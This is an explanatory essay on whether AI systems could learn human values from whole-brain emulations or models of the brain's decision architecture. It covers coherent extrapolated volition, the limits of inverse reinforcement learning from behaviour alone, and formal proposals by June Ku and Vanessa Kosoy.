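# Whole-brain emulation and the human decision architecture as sources for learning human values

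## What would it mean to learn human values from the brain?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Value learning is the branch of alignment that tries to get an AI to infer what humans value, instead of having people write its goal by hand. Most value learning starts from what people say and do, but a smaller group of proposals starts from the brain. Some involve copying a particular brain into software and running the copy, which is called whole-brain emulation. Others involve working out how a brain forms beliefs, goals and choices. The human decision architecture is the set of brain parts that do this, described by what they compute and how they interact.

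The argument for inferring goals is that hand-written ones can go badly wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. But an AI that infers goals still needs at least a definition of "human values" to converge on them, according to the forum essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. The brain-based proposals differ a good deal in where they would get this definition.

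### Utility, reward and a cup of coffee

Suppose that every morning a woman walks past a café two minutes from her door and buys her coffee at another one seven minutes away. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. A simple one for her is U = q − ct, where q is how much she likes the coffee, t is the walk in minutes, and c is how much she dislikes each minute of walking. If she chooses by that function, the farther café must score higher: q(far) − 7c > q(near) − 2c. So her preference for the farther café's coffee outweighs her dislike of walking five more minutes.

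That is a small example of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The method assumes that the agent chooses well according to some reward function, then searches for functions under which the observed choices would be good ones. One morning's walk gives only an inequality, which more mornings with other distances and prices would tighten. But the inference also depends on a guess about what she believes. If she has never noticed that the nearer place sells coffee, we can't infer her taste from her walk. This is one of several reasons why behaviour alone may not be enough to determine what someone values.

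A reward function is the rule that produces the signal a system uses to learn what to pursue. A robot learning to fetch coffee might gain ten points for each cup it delivers and lose one for each minute it takes. In textbook models, reward and utility often coincide, but in people they can differ. Sugar is rewarding from birth, yet an adult may drink her coffee black and be glad that she does. Anyone who wants to learn values from a brain has to decide which of the two to look for.

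### Neurons, wiring and genes

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and, when they add up to enough, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. It passes the signal to another cell at a junction called a synapse, and the strength of that junction can change with experience. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes, but each cell reads only some of them to make their products, mostly proteins, in a process called gene expression. Neuroscientists sort cells into cell types by shared features, now mainly by which genes the cells express.

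Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscope images, which show which neuron connects to which. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that these images show little of the receptors and ion channels that govern how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires.

### Copying a brain and understanding one

The usual terms for distinguishing copying a brain from understanding it come from the British neuroscientist David Marr. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), Marr and Poggio argued that the central nervous system must be explained at four nearly independent levels. Cognitive scientists now usually count three: what a system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what hardware it runs on.

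*Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a University of Edinburgh course page, goes through the levels using Marr's own example, a cash register. The register performs addition, and the theory of addition explains why the total does not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. The register's algorithm is to add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. Its hardware might be metal wheels, or wires and transistors.

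A mechanic could build a working copy of such a register wheel by wheel without ever learning that it adds. Someone who knew arithmetic but not the register's design could build one that worked with entirely different parts. In a brain, the hardware is neurons, synapses and their chemistry. The algorithm would be the way the brain represents options and compares them. The computation would be the problem this comparison solves, perhaps picking the action that best serves a person's goals given their beliefs. The goal of value-learning proposals based on understanding the brain is a decision algorithm, a formal description of an agent's beliefs, preferences and rule for choosing, which belongs to the algorithmic and computational levels. The brain is harder to analyse than a cash register in one respect, because everybody knew what cash registers were for before Marr analysed one, and no such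 specification exists for the brain.

Whole-brain emulation aims to copy the brain's mechanisms without requiring a full explanation of how they work. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the field's roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) adopted the working hypothesis that an emulator needs only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its states change from moment to moment. They considered why a piece of cortex is organised as it is to be a logically separate question, and thought it entirely possible to know every component and interaction and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence. In practice, they added, researchers need some functional understanding to recognise which data matter, and must know enough about higher-level phenomena to test the result.

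The more detailed a copy of the brain is, the less its makers need to understand how the brain works. A model built from whole brain regions needs little computing power but a great deal of theory about what each region does, while a model built from molecules needs little such theory but vast amounts of data and computation. Emulation is therefore feasible only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, finer details stop affecting larger events. A computer's logic operations, for example, do not depend on the precise currents in its circuits. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, participants placed the brain's level of separation somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemical concentrations inside the cells.

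### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of description. For example, a device that looked up every total in a printed table would simulate a mechanical cash register, and software that modelled the turning of each wheel would emulate it. In their stricter definition, the original system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once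 the states of the two systems are paired one-to-one.

The strict version is hard to apply to brains, because chaotic systems diverge even from almost identical starting points. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, in which the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy behaves as the original might have.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the author's style and expressed views. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model is limited by an information bottleneck, since a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine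 the state of the writer's brain.

The bottleneck matters for values as much as for memories. A powerful AI acting for someone will face choices that the person never wrote about or met, and in those cases a simulation may produce only what sounds like the person. A model that learned from a lifetime of letters and recordings would have fewer gaps to fill than one that learned from a diary, but it would still be guessing wherever the record left several answers open. A model can also qualify as an emulation without closely matching the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum properties for an emulation and treat its faithfulness to the biological original as a separate quantity to measure. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons.

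### Coherent extrapolated volition

Even a perfect record of what someone wants now may be the wrong thing to give an AI. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision to take box A from his volition, which is to take box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

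Yudkowsky calls the procedure for getting from Fred's decision to his volition a dynamic. It requires knowledge of Fred, which might include a complete readout of his brain state or an approximate model of his mind. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. Access to Fred's mind would reveal that his motive is hatred and his explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if his hatred were reduced. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, although Fred's stated reason and his decision both favour it.

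Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to humankind. The AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, and it would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would stop guessing and call a programmer or shut down. Philosophers use the term "indirect normativity" for this general strategy of defining an AI's goal as the result of a specified process of reflection.

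LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* records that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it came out, partly because it conflated a procedure for starting an AI with a picture of a nice place to live. Yet it remains the reference point for later work. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition, recommends the proposal for a project's second advanced AI but advises against it for the first, because even terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" look complicated and value-laden.

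### Porter's case for applied neuroscience

Yudkowsky expected an AI to carry out the extrapolation. Mitchell Porter, a long-time LessWrong contributor, has argued since about 2010 that human scientists could do the groundwork, because achieving coherent extrapolated volition is basically applied neuroscience. Porter (2012), in *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, divides the work into three steps. First, cognitive neuroscientists find out how humans make choices and isolate the core of that process. Researchers then use reflective decision theory, the study of how an agent should revise its own way of deciding, to idealise the process by the standards people already apply to themselves. Finally, engineers build the resulting procedure into an AI.

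Porter's model case is an AI friendly to *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. The designers would first work out the worm's utility function or decision procedure, then decide how to combine the interests of many worms, and then build the AI. Porter grants that the human case is much harder and brings new complications at the first two steps, but sees no difference in kind.

Much of Porter's argument depends on the word "applied". Porter accepts that neuroscience by itself would give a neutral causal description of the brain, from which an engineer could not determine which parts an AI should honour. Porter therefore proposes taking the standards for idealising human choice from human cognition too, by studying how people judge and revise their own desires. Porter also expects the result to be abstract. It would not include a love of food or travel as a first principle, since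 people can form views about how to treat beings that care for neither.

The second step is the weak one because it needs a theory that nobody had when Porter proposed it. A commenter on the 2012 post replied that the only viable approach at the time was indirect, with an AI deferring to what a modelled human would conclude, and asked to hear about any direct approach Porter found. Porter had predicted that a research community would have a tentative, neuroscience-based draft of an AI's values before advanced AI was near, but has since called the approach a path not taken.

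### What an AI could take from a brain

The most direct use of brain knowledge is to infer a particular person's goals. Researchers or an AI would work out, from a physical description of the person's brain, which beliefs and preferences it implements. Done well, this would separate the coffee drinker's taste from her ignorance of the nearer café, and Fred's hatred from his principles. Such inference requires data on the individual and an understanding of the brain at Marr's upper levels.

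An emulated person could instead do the deliberating. Designers would run a copy of someone, give it time and information, and let its conclusions define the AI's goal. They wouldn't have to know how the copy reaches its conclusions, so this approach requires little theory, but it does require a very good copy. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species from one that keeps most of the memories and skills of a particular brain. A designer who wants a trusted person's judgement needs the second kind. Porter dismisses the idea as having "zero practical value", mainly because anyone with the hardware and expertise to emulate a human brain will most likely have non-human AI already. This objection is about timing and doesn't address whether the copy's conclusions would be good.

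The remaining use is to copy the innate drives from which values develop. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and learns within a lifetime, and a largely innate steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies drives and rewards. An AI with its own version of the drives behind human kindness might come to care about people through experience. Having those drives would not give it any existing person's values, just as sharing its parents' drives does not give a child their values. Its designers would need to understand the steering subsystem well, but they would not need to scan a particular person's brain, because humans largely share these drives.

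Inferring goals and copying drives both assume that the parts of the brain that produce values can be separated from the rest. The forum post *Neuroscience and Alignment* states the hope that there may be clean values, or generators of values, that researchers could understand without understanding everything else. If there are none, according to the post, the only aligned AIs will be emulations of human brains. The post presents the brain as a working example of a value-aligned system that ordinary science can study with little need for philosophy.

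One commenter objected that the brain's moral reasoning is aligned with human values only as a puddle is aligned with the hole it sits in. Social pressure, biology and the brain's limited size all constrain that reasoning, and the same algorithms in a brain hundreds of times larger might reach very different results. The post's author replied that finding out what does and does not determine a person's values is a technical problem, however hard. That may be so, but someone would still have to choose which of those influences to preserve in a mind that no longer has a human's body, social surroundings or limits.

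## Why is behaviour not enough to reveal what people value?

We could infer the coffee drinker's taste from her walk only by assuming that she chooses well. People often choose badly, and an AI that assumed otherwise would conclude that people who miss deadlines wanted to miss them. A better system would try to learn both what a person wants and how their choices go wrong. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; NeurIPS 2018) proved that an AI cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, however much of it the AI sees.

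### Planners and rewards

A policy π specifies what a person does in every situation. A reward function R scores each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's reasoning, skill and bias. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, and the AI's task is to infer the right pair from π. To make this task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π completely. It can then predict everything the person would ever do, so it would learn nothing more from further observation.

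"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour by itself therefore rules out no reward function. An AI that has only behaviour to go on is like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and has to name the first.

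An AI that doesn't know R could perform badly. Its regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever an AI does without knowing R, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

Three pairs fit any policy perfectly while revealing nothing useful about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

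- (p_π, 0). The planner p_π follows π regardless of reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- (p_g, R_π). The reward R_π(s, a) is 1 if a is what the person does in situation s, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, which is always π(s). No policy could earn more, so this person is perfectly rational and wants only to do what they in fact do.
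- (−p_g, −R_π). The planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for what the person does and 0 for everything else. The two reversals cancel out.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged for any pair, not only the greedy one. If −p is the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

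### A lost game of chess

Suppose a club player who usually plays sensibly takes a pawn with his queen, and his opponent checkmates him on the next move. Most onlookers would say he wanted to win and missed the threat. His other games are evidence against the idea that he wanted to lose and played well towards that end, because a skilled player who wanted to lose would do it much faster. But they are not evidence against the degenerate pairs, which fit every move he would make in any game.

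| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses | What an AI serving him would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair (p, R) | To win | Sensibly, with oversights | Warn him of the checkmate |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Makes his moves regardless | Anything at all |
| (p_g, R_π) | To make exactly the moves he makes | Perfectly | Help him take the pawn |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To make any other move | Always picks what he likes least | Stop him taking the pawn |
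| Ordinary pair reversed (−p, −R) | To lose | Steers away from losing, with oversights | Help him lose |

All five explanations predict the same moves in every game he will ever play, so an AI could predict people's behaviour perfectly without knowing how to help them.

### Why simplicity does not remove the bad explanations

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Its most general formal version measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, called its Kolmogorov complexity K. One might hope that strange explanations of a chess player would need longer programs than the ordinary one.

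Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour does not reveal what people value. A program can generate a policy from any planner and reward function that fit it, by applying one to the other, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs need only a few more lines of code than the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every pair (p, R) that fits, where K measures complexity and c is small in any reasonable programming language. The same bound holds for the other two degenerate pairs. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few symbols, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose.

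Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it remains even if the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow combinations that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

It is a conjecture that the ordinary explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and Mindermann and Armstrong support it by pointing to how much detail the ordinary explanation must contain. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of every such bias in every situation. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias,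 and people disagree about that both across and within cultures. Even one person's answers can change with the order of the questions.

These reasons are open to an objection. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available, if the behaviour really does come from a mind that pursues goals in a biased way. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would contain the ordinary explanation and a little more. But the ordinary explanation would be shorter by only a few lines of code, and a different programming language might reverse the result. Another possible objection is that simplicity serves physicists well, even though one could "explain" the universe with empty laws by putting every event into the starting conditions. But physicists can test many of their rival theories by prediction, and prediction cannot separate the five accounts of the chess player.

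### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and compare their result to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

The most common normative assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often. In a standard version, the probability π(a|s) of action a in situation s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking a, and σ measures how noisy their choices are. Then log[π(a|s)/π(a′|s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]/σ, so how often someone picks one action over another shows how much better they expect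 it to be. This assumption rules out the possibility that a chess player who keeps playing well wants to lose.

Behaviour can still reveal enough about what people value to be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

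Even so, the reward function is still not unique. A policy fixes only the differences between actions in each situation, which leaves one number per situation free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) puts the limit precisely: behaviour determines reward only up to a "potential", a function h(s) of the situation. If r is the true reward, β is the weight on the next step and p(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a leads to s′, then

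r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′|s, a) − h(s)

produces the same behaviour as r for any h. In effect, r_h pays a bonus for reaching a situation and takes it back on leaving.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the AI sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward function fits the person's behaviour perfectly, but it treats the coffee drinker's seven-minute walk as valuable in itself, when she only wants the coffee at the end of it. If the two cafés swapped premises, the AI would still send her on the long walk, even though it now led to the worse coffee.

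Economists and computer scientists have several ways to narrow down what people value. They can assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, or that the reward for one action in each situation is already known, such as zero for giving up on a serial novel. If they assume the wrong reward for that action, the rewards they infer for other actions are distorted, even though the model still fits perfectly. Observing people in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects can determine the reward up to a constant. But all of these methods assume a model of the planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem the planner is unknown, and observing more environments does not necessarily solve the problem.

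Research on interacting agents has a similar limit. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to find a reward that preserves the players' strategic behaviour rather than recover the exact reward, but it still assumes that some players are approximately optimal.

### When the model of the person is wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies where actions vary continuously, as in steering. For any model and any set of observed choices, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model and whose most likely choices are exactly the observed ones, but whose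 reward function the AI gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value.

That person is contrived, because the proof alters their behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. The encouraging result excludes such cases by requiring, roughly, that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward grows never becomes more attractive again as it grows further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

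E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π*‖π̃)]

where θ* and θ̃ are the parameters of the true and inferred reward functions, D measures how far the person's real behaviour π* departs from the model π̃, and c is a positive constant. Halving the model's error halves the bound on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in small grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft, with both simulated biases and real human players.

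Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford are less optimistic. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out exactly how far a person may depart from each standard model before the inference fails. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis and criticises Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Skalse and Abate found that ambiguity about the reward does no harm if the AI uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but may do harm in a new one. They also found that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but that even a mild mistake about how steeply a person discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the reward. Most methods assume exponential discounting, although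 much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a steep drop at first that then levels off.

The two sets of results are compatible. Better models of people should usually help, but some errors matter far more than others, and an AI that meets unfamiliar situations is the most exposed to them. Irrationality may not be the main obstacle. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that irrationality sometimes made rewards easier to infer, and that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further off. An AI that assumes ordinary noisy rationality concludes that the agent values the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one.

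### Adding other kinds of evidence

An AI can also ask people what they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people often do not behave as they would like a machine to behave, and that well-chosen questions can separate what matters to them from what doesn't. A commenter on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to be more impatient in their actions than in their judgements, so differences between the two might expose bias. But an AI would still need to assume that only the biases differ, not the preferences.

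Answers to questions are behaviour too, and interpreting them also depends on a model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that any method that learns a reward function from human feedback must make an assumption about how people form the preferences they express. They tested whether researchers could influence people to express preferences that better fit the assumed model. Such influence might make the data easier to interpret, but it does not show that the model was right about what people wanted.

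Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias", let an AI make sense of everything that people have written about motives and mistakes. Without those labels, the AI can treat a psychology paper only as more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are so entangled that the AI misclassifies them as soon as it moves beyond the labelled cases. Language models now discuss human motives fluently, which favours the optimistic scenario in familiar situations. Their fluency is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, where people disagree about what counts as a bias.

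### What brain data would add

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent does help. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. If she wants money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, her program estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below half. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call here. Anyone who could read her program could tell which one she has.

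But they would know it only if the variables named "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" meant what their names suggest, and a brain has no such labels. Byrnes raised this issue in a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, asking whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a further function that maps brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases.

Studying the brain directly would help to some extent. Suppose that neuroscientists found a signal in a chess player's brain that rises with his prospects of winning. They could then run a perturbation experiment, switching chosen neurons on or off to change the signal. If his moves changed as a result, his brain would not be running a planner that makes the same moves whatever his goals are. Behaviour alone could not show this, because it doesn't reveal what he would do with different goals.

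The experiment would not show that the signal is a preference. A mechanism that picks the option with the highest signal also picks the one with the lowest value when the signal's sign is flipped, so the choice of sign remains a matter of interpretation. Researchers could also count almost the whole brain as "preferences" and leave only the final command to the hand as the planner, in which case the player would again count as wanting exactly what he does. The brain may not have clear boundaries to guide this division. Armstrong points out that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the machinery of disgust.

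Getting further requires assumptions about what makes an internal state a preference, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. June Ku has proposed formal criteria for linking internal states to preferences, and Armstrong later drew up a research agenda for choosing these assumptions.

Brain data could also correct mistakes about how steeply a person discounts the future and what they expect their actions to lead to. Skalse and Abate found that inference is most sensitive to these mistakes. Recordings might also show that the chess player never considered the checkmate. Calling his move a mistake would still require assuming that a player who overlooks a threat did not mean to walk into it, but few people would dispute that, and it is a much smaller assumption than noisy rationality in everything he does.

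## How could goals be read off a physical description of a brain?

A brain's beliefs and preferences are not labeled, so finding them requires a definition that applies to neurons. Two AI theorists have tried to write one precise enough for a computer to follow. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI (2019) starts from a complete physical description of a brain and looks for the decision algorithm the brain carries out. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (2022) would have an AI search its model of the universe for the agents that could have prevented its creation, pick out the humans among them, and infer what they are trying to achieve. Both proposals define what an AI should look for without depending on any particular discovery about how brains work.

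### A brain as a causal model

In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), June Ku focuses on the philosophy by assuming unlimited computing power and a causal model of the whole world, detailed enough to capture the physical workings of every adult's brain. Ku imagines an oracle that supplies the model, but thinks whole-brain emulations would probably work too.

The causal models are the kind developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside it, and internal variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. Users of the model can set a variable by hand and work out what would follow, which a table of correlations does not allow. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) represents a brain compactly, as a causal Markov model. The Markov model contains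 a rule for how the brain's state at each moment depends on its state just before. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a causal model with a copy of every variable for every moment. The variables might be whether each neuron is firing, and the background variables would include signals arriving from the eyes.

A decision algorithm also changes state by a rule, but its states consist of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences. Ku defines it as a tuple (an ordered list) of mathematical objects that together must represent what the agent senses, believes, prefers and decides, and how each state leads to the next. A first-order utility function scores outcomes in the world, and higher-order utility functions score ways of valuing and deciding.

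An implementation function f connects the two descriptions by translating each brain state into a decision state. One can then get from a brain state to a decision by letting the brain's physics run for a moment and translating the result, or by translating first and then applying the decision algorithm's rule. Ku requires both routes to arrive at the same result every time. If T is the brain's rule, D is the algorithm's rule, b is a brain state and x is an input, this means that

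f(T(b, x)) = D(f(b), x)

for every b and x.

### A toy brain with four states

Imagine an animal that lives in a trench and has two brain cells. Its smell cell stores whether the latest smell came from the left or the right. Its hunger cell is on or off. When the hunger cell is on, the animal moves towards the stored side. Otherwise, it stays still.

Suppose the animal is hungry, its smell cell is set to "right", and a smell arrives from the left. On the physical route, the smell cell switches to "left", and f translates the new state as "believes the smell came from the left and wants to reach it". On the other route, f translates the old state as "believes the smell came from the right and wants to reach it", and the decision algorithm then updates the belief to "left". Both routes give the same belief and desire, and the animal goes left. The same check works for every other state and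 smell, so this algorithm fits.

This interpretation isn't the only one that fits. The smell cell's "left" setting could stand for a belief that the smell came from the right, and hunger could stand for a desire to get away from smells. When a smell arrived from the left, the animal would believe it came from the right and flee left, so both routes would agree here too.

| Interpretation | Belief after a smell from the left | Desire when hungry | Choice | What is wrong with it |
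|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | It came from the left | To reach the smell | Best option | Nothing |
| Deluded avoider | It came from the right | To get away from the smell | Best option | Its beliefs contradict its senses |
| Self-defeating avoider | It came from the left | To get away from the smell | Worst option | It works against its own desires |
| Creature of habit | None | To make whatever movement it makes | Best option | It leaves the brain's workings unexplained |

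Ku has four criteria for choosing among algorithms that fit. One is coherence, which means that the algorithm's credences obey the laws of probability and agree with the causal models it represents. In Ku's theory, the simplest mental contents are sense data that refer only to their own occurrence, and the brain builds all its other concepts by combining these logically and causally. An animal that senses a smell from the left but gives no credence to having sensed it is incoherent, so this criterion excludes the deluded avoider. Another is instrumental rationality, which means that the agent chooses well by its own preferences. It excludes the self-defeating avoider. A third is ambition, which means that the algorithm explains as much as possible. It counts against the creature of habit.

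The remaining criterion is compression, which means that the algorithm should describe how the brain changes state much more briefly than a list of every transition would. Compression hardly matters with four states, but in a real brain "looks for food where it last smelt some" might replace an enormous number of statements about individual neurons.

All four interpretations predict the same movements, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests they would. Seeing inside the animal doesn't settle which one is right either, because the deluded avoider interpretation fits the smell cell's activity perfectly. The choice among them depends mostly on Ku's criteria, which are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Ku describes part of the selection as maximising charity, the philosophers' term for interpreting others as reasonable where possible.

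Most people would accept these assumptions for a hungry animal in a trench, but it is hard to weigh them against one another in a brain that is partly irrational. If instrumental rationality gets too much weight, the chess player who overlooked a checkmate is interpreted as having wanted to lose that game. If it gets too little, the self-defeating interpretations return. Ku looks for the algorithm that best satisfies the criteria together, so someone has to decide how to trade compression against rationality, and different decisions could give the same person different values.

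### What people would want to want

A utility function found this way would include desires the person regrets. Ku therefore defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value and how to decide, while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. The brain's own higher-order utility functions determine which decisions are better.

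Suppose a man resents his sister and wishes he didn't. The AI would simulate every possible continuation of him and weight each one's utility function by how well the continuation's decisions satisfy his higher-order standards, how far it remains the same agent, and how likely it is. A continuation in which he thinks the quarrel over and lets it go would count heavily. One in which he broods until the resentment hardens would count for less, because that goes against his own standards. One in which a head injury wipes out the resentment would also count for little, because his standards would have played no part in the change. The AI would then combine the weighted utility functions using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many sets of preferences into one.

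Ku first tried to extract a person's higher-order standards and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy for that. A commenter asked how the theory could tell distortions from values, since what one person considers a bias another may consider a taste, and quirks are much of what makes people individuals. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in value that does not come from satisfying higher-order standards. Ku expects this definition to cover noise and bias, but does not define distortion in terms of them.

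Ku's answer makes each person the judge of their own distortions, which seems right for the man and his sister but is less reassuring when the higher-order standards are themselves the problem. In the discussion of Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), a commenter suggested that competition for status may make people want to protect their moral views from further reflection. Ku replied that the theory avoids such distortions and follows only correct reasoning from the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reflect. That works if the wish to stop reflecting conflicts with a deeper standard, but if a zealot's deepest standard is never to reconsider, the theory provides no basis for overruling that standard.

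The AI's goal would come from applying a social welfare function again, this time across people. Two people may have quite different concepts, so Ku first converts each rational utility function from the brain's own terms to the things in the world those terms refer to. Ku compares the combined utility function to a centre of gravity among everyone's utility functions.

Readers found two problems with this step. The first version only ranked outcomes, and a ranking can't determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed to rank gambles as well. The compromise also depends on how finely the AI divides up the outcomes. Suppose the AI counts the pairs of outcomes that two people rank differently. If one prefers a museum visit to a picnic and the other prefers the picnic, they disagree on one pair. If the AI lists "picnic under the oak" and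 "picnic under the elm" separately, they disagree on two, even though neither cares about the tree. Ku's first version assumes that the AI already has the right list.

### Finding the AI's makers

Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), does not require anyone to give the AI a model of a brain. It builds on a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that the theory is for situations in which one cannot assume that the real environment is among the hypotheses a learner considers. Any AI in the real world is in this situation, because the world is too complicated for a computer inside it to model exactly. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can therefore leave some probabilities unspecified.

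*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, extends infra-Bayesian theory to joint hypotheses about physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and determines, roughly, which programs the universe is running. The universe is running a program if the world would look different had the program given a different result, and is not running it if nothing would have changed. For example, when a shop's till adds up a bill and prints 30, a different result from the addition program would have meant a different receipt, so the universe is running that program.

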